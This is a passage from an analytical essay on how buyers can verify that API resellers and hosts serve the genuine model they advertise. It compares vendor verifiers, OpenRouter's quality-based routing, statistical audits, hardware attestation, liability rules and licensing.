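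Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so that they can correct mistakes before release, and promises a public leaderboard. It also found that many poor results came from wrong settings. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post by an engineer on the vLLM project's website, describes using the first verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The test exposed a correctable fault rather than a dishonest host, and the resulting advice was to use versions of Kimi K2 with updated templates for formatting conversations.

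Moonshot has a conflict of interest because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it tests. In its 2025 announcement, it cited an outside evaluation as evidence that its own service was much better at tool calls. But it also has a reason to help hosts improve, since customers may blame Moonshot when a host runs Kimi badly. Wu and colleagues say the verifier needs about 4,000 requests per host and warn that a host could recognise its fixed questions.

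OpenRouter, the routing platform, can observe how hosts serve ordinary customers. In October 2025 it began sending some tool-using requests only to hosts with good records. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) describes a plan to benchmark hosts after each new model release, show them the results privately, remove those that perform badly and reinstate them once they fix the problem.

By March 2026 OpenRouter was recalculating hosts' scores about every five minutes. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes how the scores combine speed, benchmark results and the accuracy of tool calls in real traffic. Hosts that are unusually bad on any of these measures go to the back of the queue, while new hosts stay in the middle until they have handled enough requests.

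| Model | Change after the new routing |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Tool-call errors fell by 88% |
| GLM-4.7 | Tool-call errors fell by 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Tool-call errors fell from 5.6% to 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Tool-call errors fell by 16%; score on an airline customer-service benchmark rose from 69% to 74% |

This arrangement solves several problems with relay audits. The audit consists of ordinary requests, so a host can't treat audit traffic differently, and it loses customers within minutes of a bad result. Buyers don't have to understand the scores, because OpenRouter acts on them. The new routing may also favour hosts that charge more than the cheapest, which would give good sellers the reward they need.

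However, the scores don't show which model answered. A cheaper model that made valid tool calls could pass the tool-call check, though the benchmarks might expose it. OpenRouter also compares hosts with one another, so if most of them degraded a model in the same way, none would look unusual.

Clark writes that OpenRouter does not believe any of its hosts has deliberately reduced quality, and Oliva attributes most tool-call failures to the software that interprets the calls. OpenRouter depends on these hosts for its supply, so it has some reason to judge them generously. But in a discussion copied in Hacker News' *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of a smaller gateway called Glama says that it removed every third-party host because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The operator adds that a way to vet hosts would let Glama offer a wider choice.

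Glama could not distinguish honest hosts from dishonest ones, so it dropped them all, which is a small but direct example of Akerlof's problem. Its operator expected verification to bring some hosts back. The evidence is only one forum comment, but it concerns lawful sellers of access to models with public weights, where a certificate has the best chance of working.

A strict comparison would reject too many honest hosts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared pairs of hosts offering the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which it attributed to compression and software. *API-TAIL* therefore compares each endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. It flagged no more than 6.9% of audits at any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. It would have flagged the developer's own service if it had not allowed for settings that discourage repetition.

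An *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in access charges. When a substitute handled only 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In one of the other three trials, the test never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. A certificate based on this method could exclude most cheap substitutes but would not guarantee the exact version.

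### Attestation

Attestation could let customers check a model's identity without inferring it from the model's answers. The host runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which measures the software and weights and signs the result. A customer compares that measurement with published values before sending a request. Cai and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

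| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

A busy host would lose about 3% of its output. If its cost per answer rose in proportion, genuine access that cost 0.6 would cost about 0.62. That is a small increase for evidence that a host cannot fake by recognising test questions. The overhead might differ for larger models that run across many chips.

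Customers would have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the host. They would also need open-source serving software and a reliable list of measurements for each model. A host of DeepSeek or Kimi could provide this without needing anyone else's permission to resell the model, but it would have to buy suitable hardware.

A relay cannot attest that GPT-5 produced a response, because GPT-5 runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI would have to produce the evidence and let relays pass it on. In principle, a relay could run its gateway software in protected hardware and prove that it forwards every request to OpenAI's official address. But many relays buy access from account pools, so the proof would also have to cover suppliers that want to remain hidden.

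### The schemes against the five conditions

Certification worked in other markets when marks were hard to forge, auditors did not depend on the seller, checks continued, buyers noticed the results, and good sellers could enter.

| Scheme | Hard to forge? | Independent of the seller? | Do checks continue? | Can buyers use the result? | Can genuine sellers enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own badge | No | No | No | It tells them nothing | Yes, but with no advantage |
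| Test site | Yes, if buyers consult the site | Yes, unless relays fund it | Only while somebody runs tests | Yes, with care | Yes, at the risk of bans |
| Zhang and colleagues' protocol | Yes, unless the relay recognises the test | Yes | Yes, if the buyer repeats it | Only with skill and official answers | Few, because most are unregistered |
| Moonshot's verifier | Yes, unless the host recognises the test | Yes, but Moonshot competes with hosts | Yes, if Moonshot updates the leaderboard | Yes | Yes, for Kimi models |
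| OpenRouter's routing | Yes | Mostly | Every few minutes | Yes, automatically | Yes, for hosts it accepts |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if customers check each connection | Yes, with suitable software | Yes, for open-weight models |

The schemes that work best are mostly available for models that buyers can already obtain lawfully. The growth of documented resale suggests that these buyers value knowing where their access comes from. A blogger writing as gogoduck912 puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $10 million in October 2025 and $50 million by the first quarter of 2026. But demand for models was rising everywhere, and OpenRouter is also convenient, so quality checks may account for little of that growth.

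### Liability, licences and wider official access

Making sellers pay for substitution would address conversion directly, much as the liability rule did in the experiments with language models as buyers and sellers. At a certified price of 0.91, a relay saves 0.55 each time it substitutes. If the only penalty were a refund, buyers would have to win one for about 60% of substituted answers to make substitution unprofitable, but 20% would be enough if the relay owed three times the price.

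Few relay customers could collect compensation from an anonymous operator, who might also blame a supplier. A marketplace could make liability easier to enforce by holding part of each seller's income until the seller had passed several audits. Sellers would also gain less by disappearing with customers' prepayments.

Licensing would make sellers easier to find and make it harder for them to take new identities. Ji Yan, the China Mobile specialist quoted by 杨, advises buyers to check a relay's business and website registration, the official source of its models and its data protection. Ji recommends platforms run by state-owned companies and large cloud providers, including China Mobile's own, which offers more than 300 models. A licensed seller can still substitute a different model, since none of Ji's checks would detect this. But it cannot easily return under another name after failing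 an audit, so licences and audits would work better together. Neither would give a reseller permission from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Wider official access would help the buyers certificates are least likely to reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic discounts, sponsored access for researchers, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries, as far as export controls allow. These measures would give buyers access to genuine models without bringing genuine resellers back into the market. A buyer who could pay the developer's list price would save only 9% by using a certified relay at 0.91 of that price, and would still run some risk of getting a substitute.

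The researchers also ask developers to give outsiders a simple way to verify a model's identity. A digital signature covering each answer's text and the model's name would let even a captive buyer check every answer without an official account. But it would also make shared and stolen accounts, which developers are trying to close, more valuable to the people who sell them.
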